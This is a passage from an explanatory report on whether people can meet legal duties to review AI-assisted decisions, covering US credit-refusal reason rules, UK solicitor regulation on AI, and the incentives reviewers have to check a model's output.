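Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant specific reasons. The CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, interprets this as requiring lenders to disclose the principal reasons, but not a set number of them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a trade association's summary, quotes the rule that a lender can't just cite its internal policies or a failure to reach a qualifying score. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence".

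A list of factors would therefore meet the duty, although Fok and Weld found this kind of explanation least useful for checking an answer. If the loan officer had accepted the mistaken refusal, the lender could have given "debt payments relative to income" as the reason. The applicant would have learned which factor mattered, but not that the limit was 40% or that the model had used her take-home pay.

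The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must be the real ones. In 2023 the CFPB told lenders using AI that they could not rely on the reasons in its sample forms if these did not accurately reflect why they had refused. The CFPB withdrew that guidance in May 2025, along with the other documents listed in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final. Regulation B still requires lenders to give the principal reasons.

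In the earlier example, the model cited debts of 43%, but a note from another lender had caused its recommendation. If the officer accepts the recommendation without checking it, the stated reason for the refusal may be false. If she calculates the percentage herself and refuses because the policy requires it, debts are the reason for her decision, whatever influenced the model. A proper review can therefore make the stated reason true as well as catch mistakes.

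### Solicitors who use AI

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, added sections on AI to its guidance *Effective supervision* in June 2026. The guidance tells firms to ensure that AI-assisted work gets "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement" and that an authorised individual keeps ultimate responsibility for it. It creates no new standards and does not specify how much of a model's output a solicitor must read.

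Its general advice on supervision gives a better idea of what a review involves. A supervisor should check that work is accurate and meets the client's needs. High-risk work may require some awareness of every file. For routine work, a small sample may be enough if it includes items that nobody asked the supervisor to review. In one fictional case, paralegals use a template to advise clients after a housing developer has changed its standard lease. The supervising partner makes no meaningful checks, and nobody notices the problem for over five years. A model that applied a superseded policy could cause the same problem.

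The SRA's warning notice *Misuse of AI* (2026), issued in August, is more specific about sources. It says solicitors should be satisfied that every case they cite to a court is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances their argument. A citation-based explanation with links to the right passages would help them check this. They can do so without knowing what led the model to its answer.

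The notice also repeats solicitors' existing duty to tell the court about relevant cases they know of. A solicitor who never learns of an adverse case because the model missed it may not breach that duty, but could still give the client bad advice.

### Can people do what the rules expect?

| Rule | Who has to be able to check | The answer | Sources or records | The factors that drove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
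| FDA condition | Health professional | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| GDPR, as interpreted in CK's case | Person affected | No | Their own data | Gets an explanation, but no means of testing it |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Person overseeing the system | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | No | No | Gets the main elements |
| Regulation B | Credit applicant | No | No | Gets the principal reasons |
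| SRA guidance and notice | Solicitor | Yes | Yes | No |

Professionals mostly have to judge the answer and its sources, while the people affected learn which factors influenced the decision. But an applicant can't rerun a lender's model with different data, so she has to trust the lender's account of those factors. Mayne and colleagues found that models often misstate what small change would alter their answer, so the lender can't safely take that account from the model. A lender that copied such a statement into a refusal letter would often mislead the applicant. It would need to test the statement first, which none of the provisions described here expressly requires.

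In setting its condition, the FDA assumes that doctors with enough time and information can review advice properly. The agency recognises automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, but argues mainly that urgency makes it worse, citing a 2004 paper on time-critical decisions. Yet flawed advice also lowered the scores of the doctors in the Pakistan trial, who had time to consult other sources.

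Solicitors can meet the duty to confirm that a case exists, although the court records show that many lawyers have not done so. The duty to judge whether the whole answer is accurate is much harder to meet, especially when the model has left something out.

The main argument for review duties is that someone has to be responsible for a model's advice. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) points out that AI has no legal personality, so responsibility stays with the solicitor. Local Government Lawyer's *Solicitors Regulation Authority highlights concern over AI-generated inaccuracies and breaches of confidentiality* reports that Brett Dixon, vice president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, welcomed the clarity of the SRA's notice.

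Holding reviewers responsible for wrong decisions can also make checking worthwhile for them. In the earlier invented figures for 100 cases, a reviewer who accepted everything unread let through 10 wrong decisions, while one who checked properly spent 1,040 minutes and let through 2. If the penalty for each wrong decision is equivalent to x minutes of the reviewer's time, checking is better for her when 1,040 + 2x < 10x, so x has to exceed 130. If only one wrong decision in ten is discovered, the penalty for that one has to exceed 1,300 minutes, or about 22 hours.

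A penalty works only if the reviewer can catch the errors. If she can do no better than inspection did in the same example, a high enough penalty gives her a reason to ignore the model and decide alone. That may protect patients or clients, but it does not make her better at reviewing the model's advice.

Critics can therefore object that these duties assume an ability people often lack. The Vienna court similarly thought that CK's right to information would be "meaningless and useless" if she could not verify what the firm told her. Training may not solve the problem, since it did not prevent the harm in the Pakistan trial. The European Union has also relaxed its training rule. Companies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

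The objection is strongest where a rule treats the chance to review as protection in itself. It is weaker against the duty to verify citations, because solicitors can do that with ordinary tools. Making someone responsible is still useful when review is difficult, because that person can refuse to use the model or pay for better checks, but it is not evidence that reviewers catch errors. The FDA accepts that developers may sometimes need usability testing to show they meet its condition. If those tests included seeded errors, they could measure how many wrong recommendations doctors catch.
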